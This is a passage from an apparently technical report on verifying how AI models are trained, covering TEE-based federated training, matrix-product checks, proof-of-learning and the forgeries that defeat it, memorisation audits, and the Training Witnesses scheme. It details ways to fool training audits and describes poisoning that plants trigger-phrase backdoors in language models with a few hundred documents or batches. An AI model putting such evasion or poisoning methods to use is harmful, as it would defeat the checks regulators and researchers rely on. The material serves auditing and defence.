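With ε = 2, the attack on the CIFAR-10 model did no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 53.5%. With the much weaker setting ε = 8, accuracy was still only 72.2%. A company therefore has a strong motive to leave out the noise and claim that it was added, so users or regulators need a way to check.

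### Google's confidential federated computations

Google's solution is to move training from the phones back to its servers and run it inside TEEs. Eichner and colleagues published the design in 2024, and Daly and colleagues describe the version that now trains Gboard models. The phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and a key service, also running in TEEs, controls which programs may decrypt the data.

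1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the training program itself and the hashes of the software that may run it.
2. A phone receives the policy and a public encryption key from the key service. It checks that the log lists both the policy and the key service's software.
3. The phone encrypts its data, binds the data to the policy, and uploads it.
4. When a server later asks to process the data, the key service checks the server's attestation against the policy. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
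5. The training program adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and only then releases a model to Google.

This works like attested key release, except that the phone sends the conditions for releasing the key along with the data. The phone verifies only the key service, which verifies the training servers, so the phone can be off when training starts.

The key service also has to limit how often a program can use the data. Someone who runs the same analysis many times, with new noise each time, can average out the noise. Restarting after a crash could have the same effect. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A replacement may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because the replacement would then release the round-200 model again with different noise.

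Google can keep some of its code secret without weakening the guarantee. Differential privacy holds whatever one person's record contains, so a secret function may transform each record as long as it processes only one person's data at a time. If it could process several people's data together, it could replace everyone's records with copies of one person's, and the noise would no longer be enough to hide that person's data. The public part of the program must therefore erase the function's memory before it processes the next person's data.

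### Public logs of approved programs

A public log lets anyone see every program that a phone might accept. Without one, a phone could still check that a program was on a list from Google, but outsiders would have to examine phones one by one to find out which lists Google had sent. The log that Eichner and colleagues describe is Rekor, run by an independent non-profit organisation. Rekor signs a proof of inclusion for each entry, and Google passes the proof to the phone, so the phone doesn't have to contact the log.

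The phone must then trust Rekor's signing key. As Laurie and colleagues warned about certificate logs, an operator can also show different readers different versions of the log. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), detecting this requires parties other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. Running the log inside TEEs that keep its latest state removes the need for those parties but adds another dependence on the hardware.

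A log also can't stop Google from approving a bad program. The design lets phones require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system did not use this option when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a simpler check in another system for analysing data from users' devices. The system's developers publish the source code and the program's hash, and each device checks the TEE's program, settings and encryption keys itself.

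### The 2025 and 2026 deployments

Google first reported using the system for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) explains how Google studies people's use of generative AI tools. A language model inside a TEE turns users' data into structured summaries, and another program aggregates the summaries using differential privacy. Outside verifiers can detect certain privacy violations without the provider's cooperation.

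Daly and colleagues extended the system to model training and compared it with Google's older one. The figures for phones come from a Japanese language model, and the figures for privacy loss and training time come from an English one.

| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | model updates | encrypted training data |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
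| Privacy loss (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Can outsiders check the server's program? | no | yes, through the public log |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new English model as with the old one, and corrected its suggestions about as often.

The privacy improvement comes mostly from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were available, and one phone could contribute to as many as eight of 5,000 rounds. Because the new system had all the data on the server, it could limit each phone to three rounds and space those rounds far apart, so it needed less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

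zCDP is a variant of differential privacy that expresses the loss as a single number, ρ. A standard formula converts it to the more familiar ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, ε is about 8.3 for the older model and about 4.7 for the new one. The new figure is clearly better, but in the worst case one phone's data could still make an outcome just over 100 times as likely. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this worst case.

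The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, because the system uses only CPUs. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need GPUs inside the protected area. Google can still see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain.

Google still calls this federated learning, a term it redefined in 2024 around users' control over their data. But the raw data now leaves the phone, and its secrecy depends on TEEs in buildings that Google or another cloud provider controls. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, so an attack like TEE.fail could expose what people typed. The older system never sent this data to the server.

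### Checking a matrix product without computing it

The hospital could instead keep its sensitive data on a processor it trusts and use somebody else's GPU only for arithmetic. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less computation than producing it.

Suppose the GPU returns a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B, where all three have n rows and n columns. In Freivalds' check, which dates from 1977, the trusted processor picks a random vector r after it has received C, and tests whether:

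A(Br) = Cr

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns 51 instead of 50. The processor picks r = (2, 3).

- Br = (28, 38), and A(Br) = (104, 236).
- Cr = (104, 239), so the processor rejects the result.

The check would have missed the error if the second entry of r had been 0. In general, a wrong C differs from AB in at least one place. Once the other entries of r are fixed, the two sides can agree in the row containing that error for only one value of the entry that multiplies it. If the processor picks each entry of r from s equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/s. Repeating the check k times reduces this bound to 1/s^k, and a correct product always passes.

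The check involves three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, each of which takes n² ordinary multiplications. The direct method for computing the product takes n³. With n = 4,096:

- computing the product: 4,096³ ≈ 68.7 billion multiplications
- checking it: 3 × 4,096² ≈ 50.3 million multiplications

The check needs about 1,365 times fewer.

### Rounding, and the limits of Slalom

This reasoning requires exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally round after every operation, and the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. A correctly computed product could therefore fail the test. Allowing small differences would fix this, but whoever controls the GPU could then introduce small errors without failing the test.

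Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, avoided the problem by using whole numbers. They multiplied every weight and input by 256 and rounded the result, so that 0.3137 became 80, and did the check modulo a prime slightly below 2^24. This reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. They picked the random entries from about a million values and ran the check twice, so the chance of a false result from the GPU going undetected in a 50-layer network was less than one in 22 billion.

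Their system ran a network's simple steps inside an Intel SGX enclave and sent the matrix work to an ordinary GPU. This processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. For matrices of up to 2,048 rows, checking a product was 4 to 8 times faster than computing it, far less than the factor of nearly 700 predicted by counting multiplications. The processor still has to read every entry of all three matrices, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Larger matrices did not fit in the enclave's memory, which slowed both tasks.

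Slalom could also hide the input from the GPU. The enclave adds a random vector r to the input x and sends only the sum. For a layer f that only multiplies by weights:

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

The enclave computes f(r) in advance and subtracts it to get f(x). This works for a finished model because the weights stay the same. During training they change after every batch, so f(r) is soon out of date. The weights also vary too widely in size during training for Slalom's simple rounding method. The GPU can read the weights throughout. Tramèr and Boneh left verified training as an open problem.

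### Certified private training on an ordinary GPU

In September 2026, Ge and colleagues described a system that addresses the integrity part of this problem for differentially private training. A company trains a model on users' data, and a regulator wants evidence that it shortened the gradients and added the noise. The company has an ordinary GPU and a server whose CPU supports confidential virtual machines. The TEE on the CPU recomputes a random sample of training steps instead of using Freivalds' check on each product.

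1. The TEE gives the GPU the starting weights and a random seed that determines the records in each batch.
2. For each batch, the GPU computes the gradients, shortens them and sends the TEE their average. It can't change this answer afterwards.
3. The TEE rejects any average longer than C. It then decides at random, and in secret, whether to check the step.
4. If it does, it recomputes the average from the same records, in the background while training continues.
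5. The TEE generates the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It sends the GPU the seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.

The TEE signs a certificate for the finished model only if every check has passed. The GPU must return each gradient before it receives the noise or any information about which training steps the TEE will check. Otherwise, it could compute only the checked steps correctly, or choose a gradient that cancels the noise.

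If the TEE checks each step with probability p and the GPU forges M steps badly enough to fail a check, the chance of catching it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 10%, the TEE catches a single forged step one time in ten and a run with 50 forged steps 99.5% of the time.

At that rate, verification made fine-tuning GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models, 4.4% to 14.9% slower than the same private training without checks. Raising the rate to 15% increased the slowdown to between 11.7% and 30.2%. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

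The image model fared worse because each check added about 20 times as much overhead. Ge and colleagues checked only 2% or 5% of its steps, which caused slowdowns of 13.0% and 30.6%, respectively. By the formula above, checking 2% of steps would catch at least one of 50 forged steps only 64% of the time, and checking 5% would do so 92% of the time.

### What can still get past the checks

Rounding is a problem here too, because an attacker who controls the GPU could use the allowance for rounding error to alter the model slightly in every step. The TEE therefore adds up the small discrepancies it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large. It also repeats a calculation with greater precision when the discrepancy is unusually large. Ge and colleagues estimate that an attacker who exploited this tolerance could reduce the chance of detecting the equivalent of 40 forged steps from 98.5%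 to about 95.8%.

The system is designed to tolerate missing a few forged steps. In most of the tests with ε = 2, forging 50 steps improved the model by less than one percentage point, and in the worst case by about 2.3 points. The forgeries also caused no extra leakage that the membership attacks could measure. These results suggest that a company that only wants a better model has little to gain from a few forgeries. The gain can be larger when the noise is weaker. At ε = 8, forging 120 steps raised the image model's accuracy from 72.2% to as much as 85.4%. With only 2% of steps checked, about one such attempt in eleven would go undetected.

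The mathematical guarantee for an individual patient is much weaker. If M of T steps are forged in the most harmful way, and the dataset has N records, Ge and colleagues show that the privacy loss grows from ε to ε′, where approximately:

ε′/ε = √(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

For 1,000 patients and one forged step among 5,000, this gives a factor of about 28, and the TEE would miss the forged step nine times out of ten. Ge and colleagues reply that such an attack would mainly expose one person and do little to improve the model. That is a reasonable argument about a company's motives, but the certificate still can't rule out deliberate harm to one patient.

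The certificate also does not show who read the data during training. The GPU stores the training records without protection, so the design does not suit a hospital that distrusts the host operator. It serves users who have already given their data to a company and want to limit what the released model reveals about them.

Ge and colleagues tested the system on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, not on the V100 and A100 cards they give as examples of hardware without TEEs. A different type of GPU would require new tolerance settings. The regulator also has to trust an AMD processor that the company may keep in its own building, where it would be exposed to physical attacks like TEE.fail.

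## Proof-of-learning: auditing a training run from its saved checkpoints

Ge and colleagues' design still needs a TEE, which picks training steps and repeats them while the run is under way. An auditor can also repeat steps afterwards, on ordinary hardware, if the developer kept a detailed enough record. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for two uses. A company could show that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed as their own, and a firm that sent training work to strangers' computers could check that the work was done. In both cases a cheater wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so the scheme only has to ensure that faking a record takes more computation than an honest run.

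### The transcript and the test

The training transcript in this scheme contains:

- the model's weights, saved every k steps
- a list of the records in each batch
- a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The prover encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying it and claiming to have published it first. The prover can withhold the training data until the verifier asks for particular batches.

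1. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the prover claims a fresh start, a statistical test compares each layer's weights with the random distribution they should come from. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript.
2. For each epoch, or full pass over the data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
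3. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k recorded steps with the same batches and settings.
4. The verifier compares the result, W′, with the next checkpoint in the transcript, W, and accepts the move if:

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance.

The verifier checks the largest steps to catch an easy forgery, in which a thief could briefly train a new model, jump to the stolen weights, and then fine-tune them honestly. The transcript would contain only one false step, but it would be far larger than any real one. In Jia and colleagues' tests, checking the largest step of each epoch was enough to find the jump. The same number of random checks would have found it only once in 390 attempts.

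The check takes less compute than repeating the whole run, but not always much less. With 390 steps per epoch, 100 steps between checkpoints and one check per epoch, the verifier repeats about 26% of the training.

### Why honest runs disagree

The verifier needs a tolerance because two honest runs of the same program rarely give exactly the same weights. The cause is the same rounding that complicates Freivalds' check. On a machine that keeps three digits, for example, the order of a sum can change its result:

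- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because both additions round back down to 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Another type of GPU may split the sum differently. Either difference can change how the total is rounded. The resulting discrepancies are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

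Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained from different starting weights. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches gave 0.955. The repeated run ended almost as far from the original as a model trained from different starting weights would.

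The verifier therefore has to check short stretches instead of the whole run at once. Requiring deterministic algorithms reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. This requirement did not help a larger model, ResNet-50.

Even a rounding difference changes a hash, so the verifier must compare the weights themselves. A developer could remove the need for this comparison by making training exactly repeatable, which is the approach behind the later Training Witnesses scheme.

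### Training that goes nowhere

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* how a thief could exploit the tolerance. If two neighbouring checkpoints are closer together than δ, a training step that leaves the weights unchanged will also pass the test. The researchers built false transcripts as follows.

1. The forger draws random numbers from the required distribution and arranges them to match the stolen model, with the largest number in the place of the largest weight, and so on down. The statistical test looks at the numbers but not their positions, so it accepts a starting point that is already close to the stolen model.
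2. The forger divides the path from there to the stolen weights into moves smaller than δ.
3. The forger alters the training images slightly until the model fits them so well that training on them barely moves the weights. Ten rounds of adjustment cut the model's average error on the images, its loss, from 0.43 to 0.04.
4. The verifier repeats the steps, ends up almost where it began, and finds the next checkpoint within the tolerance.

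Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations. Zhang and colleagues count 31 for each forged step, so a false transcript of 1,000 steps would take about 40% as many as the real run. They also tried a faster forgery that adjusts many batches together. The table gives the transcript lengths at which each forgery passed and took less time than honest training.

| Model and images | Steps, first version | Steps, faster version |
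|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes from ImageNet | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The forgery even worked with images the model had never seen. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into two parts, trained a model on one, and forged a transcript using the other. This weakens the scheme as a check on training data, because a company could train on forbidden records and present a transcript built from permitted ones.

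Two obvious repairs don't help. The verifier could use a smaller tolerance late in training, when honest runs vary less, but the forger can then put the later checkpoints closer together. The verifier could also test whether the checkpoints become more accurate over time, but Zhang and colleagues defeated this test by adding noise to their forged checkpoints, with less in the later ones, so that accuracy rose much as in a real run.

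### A cheaper forgery and a better tolerance

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include the designers of the original scheme, found that the earlier attack relied on generous settings. Zhang's team had allowed 100 steps between checkpoints and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 0.1. The verifier chooses these values, and when Fang's team made both ten times smaller, the attack on CIFAR-100 stopped working.

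Their own attack avoids this weakness and needs no training. The forger again places checkpoints at small intervals between a random start and the stolen weights, but declares a learning rate so close to zero that no data could move the weights. The listed data can therefore be random. Each forged checkpoint takes no more computation than running the model forward once, whereas 100 honest training steps take about 300 times as much. With a tolerance of 0.008, the forgeries passed on both CIFAR datasets even when the verifier checked every step. A person reading the settings would probably find such a learning rate suspicious, but the learning rate is not part of the scheme's test.

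A second attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking only the Q largest steps in each epoch. The forger performs Q genuine training steps per epoch at a very high learning rate, so that they are the largest, and invents the rest. When Q was 5, the verifier selected exactly the five genuine steps. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested adding some random checks or increasing Q, both of which require the verifier to recompute more steps.

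Lowering a fixed tolerance doesn't stop the near-zero learning rate, because the forger can always make smaller moves, while honest provers start to fail. Looking for checkpoints on a straight line doesn't work either, because any closely spaced path will do. Fang and colleagues had more success when they made the tolerance depend on the size of the move. If g is the move recorded in the transcript and g′ is the move that the verifier gets by repeating the steps, the verifier accepts only if:

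length of (g − g′) < the smaller of the lengths of g and g′

Suppose a forged move has length 0.005 and the repeated steps produce almost no movement. The difference is about 0.005, which is within a fixed tolerance of 0.008, so the move passes. Under the new rule the tolerance is almost zero, so the move fails.

This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop others. They also looked for a harder kind of forgery, in which every step is real training but the run still ends at the stolen weights. No single training image moved a newly initialized model closer to the stolen one, so reordering the data is unlikely to produce such a forgery. They believed that no low-compute method existed, but proving this would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

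### When the prover did train the model

Unlike an owner whose model has been copied, a regulator is usually dealing with a company that did train the model and has a genuine transcript, but may submit a false one to hide that it trained on forbidden data.

Yonadav Shavit called this problem proof-of-training-transcript in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The prover has to show which data and settings produced the weights. Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, say that paper defined the problem but did not solve it. Their own work deals with the data.

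A company might willingly spend more on hiding forbidden data than it spent on the training run, so making a lie as expensive as training isn't enough here. Choi and colleagues therefore want to rule out every lie that a prover could feasibly compute, although they describe their tools as heuristics without a proof of security.

### Fixing the starting weights and data order

Their first tool takes away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient start. The prover hashes every record, d1 to dn, and computes a seed from the hashes:

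seed = H(H(d1) || H(d2) || … || H(dn) || r)

H is a public hash function, and r is a short random number that lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one character in one record completely changes both the starting weights and the order.

This blocks two of the tricks in Zhang's attack. The forger can no longer make the starting weights resemble the finished model. The forger also can't tailor images to a particular checkpoint, because all the data must be fixed before the forger knows which weights it will update.

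A forger could still try many values of r, hoping that one starting point leads to the desired model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for large networks, because training can produce an enormous number of different models. They acknowledge that the argument fails for simple linear models, which turn out nearly the same wherever training starts.

The method also requires the developer to have the data before training on it. A developer who receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one, but the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own actions generate the data.

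### What a model remembers

A prover could announce the required data order and then ignore it. To test this, Choi and colleagues use a pattern that they found in language models, which fit recently seen text slightly better than other text. The verifier sets some text aside from training and measures:

memorisation = average loss on the text set aside − loss on the record

It then calculates how much this value rose between one checkpoint and the next. A large rise suggests that the model trained on the record during that segment of the run.

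The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of each segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The experiments covered only language models, and the method may need changes for image models, which usually pass over a smaller dataset many times.

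To check the data order, the verifier samples records from a segment and counts how many rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the model had not just trained on them, each record would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and 16 or more out of 20 would exceed it only about 0.6% of the time.

A similar comparison limits how many records the prover could have skipped. Suppose 10% of the set-aside text falls below a certain level. Records the model never saw should fall below that level equally often. If only 2% of a segment's records do, the prover can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment.

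With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. The verifier then repeats any segments that look suspicious and a few chosen at random, which takes additional compute.

### Lies caught and additions missed

Choi and colleagues simulated several false transcripts with GPT-2. In one, they switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint. The jump in the weights was easy to see, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments. They then disguised a jump by inserting intermediate checkpoints. These showed no memorization of the data they had supposedly just been trained on, and sampling 1% of the data was enough to detect this. The same test should expose the invented checkpoints in Fang's attacks.

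Another experiment left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training, though the verifier would still have to repeat the segment to confirm the omission. The test would be useful to a hospital that pays a company to train a model on all its records.

Hidden additions are harder to detect, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized records the verifier doesn't have. In tests, adding either 50% more web text or 5% of code from GitHub to one of the run's 18 segments moved the weights noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. In both cases, repeating the segment showed that the reported data was incomplete.

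The GitHub addition was about 0.3% of the run's data, but code is very different from web text. The researchers detected additional web text at about 2.8% of the run. They warn that a "modest amount" of data in a few segments would escape detection, but they don't specify how much, so the smallest detectable addition is unknown. They also say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or a few examples planted to make the model misbehave. A company that mixed in a few hundred patients' records from another hospital could therefore pass the audit.

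A careful prover could also hide the extra movement. It could drop as many declared records as it secretly adds, so that the weights move a normal distance, but the test for missing records may then flag the segment. Or it could secretly lower the learning rate in the affected segments. Choi and colleagues leave open whether this would work without harming the model.

Random checks are weak against an addition confined to one segment. If no segment looks suspicious and the verifier repeats three of the 18 at random, it has a one in six chance of picking the one with the addition, and it uses a sixth of the original training compute. An addition spread over the whole run is easier to find because almost any segment will contain some of it.

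### The verifier sees the data and the weights

To run these checks, the verifier receives the code, the checkpoints and at least some of the training data. It also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the original run, which may be hard to get if the prover used expensive or proprietary chips.

Revealing only the batches that the verifier asks for protects less data than one might expect. If the run has E epochs of S steps, and the verifier repeats Q stretches of k steps in each epoch, Jia and colleagues estimate that:

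share of records revealed = 1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E

In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, an auditor who repeats ten consecutive steps from every epoch redoes only 2.6% of the training but sees over 99% of the records. If a run passes over its data once, as many language model runs do, the same check would reveal 2.6% of the records.

The checkpoints are also sensitive. The last one is the model the company wants to protect, and the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is the same kind of update that can expose patient records in federated learning.

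One possible solution is to run the checks on an offline computer cluster that both sides trust. Outside the cluster, the verifier would see only hashes of the data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggested this but did not build it, and it would require the two sides to agree on a machine that neither can tamper with. Cryptographic methods such as the zero-knowledge proofs discussed later could remove the need for such a machine, but Zhang and colleagues judged in 2021 that proving an entire training run cryptographically would add an overwhelming amount of computation.

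## Training Witnesses: recording every training step and re-executing a sample

In proof-of-learning, checking begins only after the training run ends. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposes doing most of the checking on the trainer's machine during the run. A program there records every update to the weights and re-executes about 1% of them. It produces a signed certificate, which a verifier can check on one processor core without repeating any training.

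The system is meant for machine-learning research, where readers usually have to trust a paper's account of how its model was trained. Its threat model is a dishonest trainer who controls the training code, data pipeline, memory and storage.

### One record for every update

The certificate begins with a number that the verifier will accept only once, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the compiled program that performs one update. The system also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain a hidden dataset and train on it without listing it as input.

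The recording program then does the following for each update.

1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the batch, and a hash of the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer hash.
3. The program hashes these entries together with the previous record and uses the result to draw a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it checks the update.
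4. To check an update, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state and runs the declared update again on the same batch. It compares the fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once. It derives the next key by hashing the current one.

As in Ge and colleagues' design, the trainer commits to the result of an update before learning whether the program will check it. Re-execution uses the same compiled program on the same hardware and gives exactly the same numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't need the tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning.

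### Searching the record for a passage

A hash of a whole batch is no help to a regulator who wants to know whether one document was in it. The program therefore also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens, t1 to tL:

passage hash = (t1 × a^(L−1) + t2 × a^(L−2) + … + tL) mod p

Here a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Suppose, as a toy example, that L is 3, a is 10 and p is 101. If the batch contains the tokens 4, 7, 2, 9, the first passage gives 472, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by p, and the second gives 729, which leaves 22. A verifier who suspects that the trainer used the passage 7, 2, 9 computes 22 and looks for it in the certificate.

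If the hash is missing, the trainer did not declare that exact passage. A paraphrase would have different hashes, and so would a copy with a token changed every few words. Because the hashes include no secret random value, anyone who has the certificate can also use it to test guesses about a patient's record.

### Why a hidden change must touch many weights

Because hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, the program multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed, randomly chosen vectors and hashes the much shorter result.

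Suppose a row contains the weights 2, 5 and 1, and the only direction is (1, 2, 2). The fingerprint is 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 14. If the trainer changes the 5 to a 6, the fingerprint becomes 16. Changing any single weight changes the fingerprint, but the trainer can restore it to 14 by also changing the last weight from 1 to 0.

The same holds for more directions. If δ is the change to a row and Q is the matrix of directions, the change is invisible only if:

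δ × Q = 0

With l random directions, any l rows of Q are almost certainly linearly independent, so l or fewer changed weights cannot cancel out. Liu and Sharma prove that an undeclared change that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. Such a change is more likely to include the one weight compared in step 4 than a change to fewer weights would be.

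### The sampling arithmetic

If re-executing a false update always exposes it, the odds follow the same formula as in Ge and colleagues' design. With each update checked with probability 0.01, the chance that k false updates all escape is:

P(escape) = 0.99^k

| False updates | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 300 | 5% |

A trainer who could start again after being caught would need fewer than three attempts, on average, to get 100 false updates through. The protocol therefore allows one attempt for each of the verifier's numbers and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

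The formula simplifies the paper's theorem. It is a reasonable estimate for updates on undeclared data, because different data normally changes the optimizer state, and the check compares all of it. The theorem also covers a trainer who keeps the optimizer state correct and hides a change to the weights from the fingerprint. Leaving out the negligible chance of breaking the hashes, the bound for one such update is:

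P(escape) ≤ 1 − 0.01 × G / N

N is the number of weights in the model, and G is the smallest number that the change must touch. If the model has a billion weights and the change touches 21 of them, the proof guarantees only about a one-in-five-billion chance of detection. It therefore offers almost no protection against very sparse changes, which may or may not be able to do much harm. Liu and Sharma tested random changes to selected parts of a model and found that those the fingerprint missed barely affected the model's output. However, a trainer would choose the weights deliberately, which might make the changes more harmful.

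### What the experiments showed

The experiments used GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When it checked 1% of updates, the system detected swapped, added and removed text almost every time, once the amount of altered text reached the range that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory. In the same comparison, the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added text.

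For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a ten-day run would take up to 11.9 days. Much of the added time goes into copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory in case the program checks the update. These measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, while a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of this size about 40 billion.

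Because the certificate reveals the fingerprint's directions, a trainer could train a model honestly and then try to alter it without changing its fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters. They optimized it to change its answers on one set of short texts while preserving its fingerprint and its answers on another set. In one version, they removed the part of each change that the fingerprint could detect. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported, and trying to preserve the fingerprint made the attack less effective.

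This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one method of attack. In exact arithmetic, the version with the detectable part removed would have left the fingerprint unchanged, so detecting it probably depended on rounding errors. The certificate also contains a full hash of each released checkpoint, which would catch any alteration to the finished model. The fingerprint matters more during the run, when the program takes no full hash of the weights.

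### A few poisoned updates can be enough

The number of false updates a trainer needs depends on the purpose of the undeclared data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

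An audit that detects false data only when it makes up a substantial fraction of the training data would miss this, but detection in Witnesses depends on the number of false updates rather than their percentage. If the 250 documents fall into 250 different batches, the formula gives a 92% chance of detecting at least one.

A dishonest trainer doesn't have to spread the poisoned text out. Souly and colleagues also trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on batches consisting entirely of poisoned text, starting from three different points in its original training. The text taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The attack worked well after four such batches at all three points. Five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones left the model's scores on standard tests almost unchanged.

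Each batch contained 1,024 text sequences, so this attack used many more poisoned examples than the first, but far fewer updates. If the program checked 1% of updates, it would miss all five false updates 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would have to check about 45% of all updates. Liu and Sharma's tests spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easier for the checks to catch.

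Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the effect of poisoned data, and in their tests the attacks on pretraining didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But a trainer who controls the whole run can put the poisoned batches last. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. If the declared dataset includes the poisoned documents, the certificate is valid, and somebody still has to inspect the data to find them.

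### An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that writes it, and that program runs on the trainer's computer. For their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a secure way to show that the program ran correctly, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof of a program's execution. The fast version they measured instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside a deliberately scrambled program so that someone who has the program and can watch it run still can't extract them. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for another use, or modify it without invalidating the certificate.

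The record of white-box cryptography gives little support for this assumption. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* describes a public contest in 2021, in which designers submitted scrambled programs that signed messages with a hidden key and other participants tried to extract the key. No submission lasted more than about two days. Witnesses discards each key after one signature, so the contest doesn't test it directly. But Witnesses also relies on a long-lived key to authenticate the first record. As with TEE.fail, one stolen key could undermine the whole scheme, because a trainer who extracted it could probably sign a whole certificate for a run that never happened.

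Liu and Sharma briefly tested the program by giving a copy to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asking it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. Liu and Sharma call this a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit, and don't claim the program is fully secure. A company with a valuable secret to hide could work on the attack for months and hire specialists.

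The recording program also runs in the same Python interpreter (the software that runs Python code) as the trainer's code. It checks for signs that the trainer has modified its functions, but its designers describe this protection as best-effort. Their threat model assumes the trainer has "full user-level control", but a company that owns the server also controls the operating system and the GPU's driver. It might use them to return the original false result when the program re-executes an update.

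A student who wants to exaggerate a result would probably find all this too much trouble, so the system seems well suited to a research leaderboard. It would provide much weaker evidence about a company that a regulator already suspects.

### What each disclosure setting certifies

What a certificate can show also depends on how much the developer discloses.

| What the developer discloses | What Witnesses can certify |
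|---|---|
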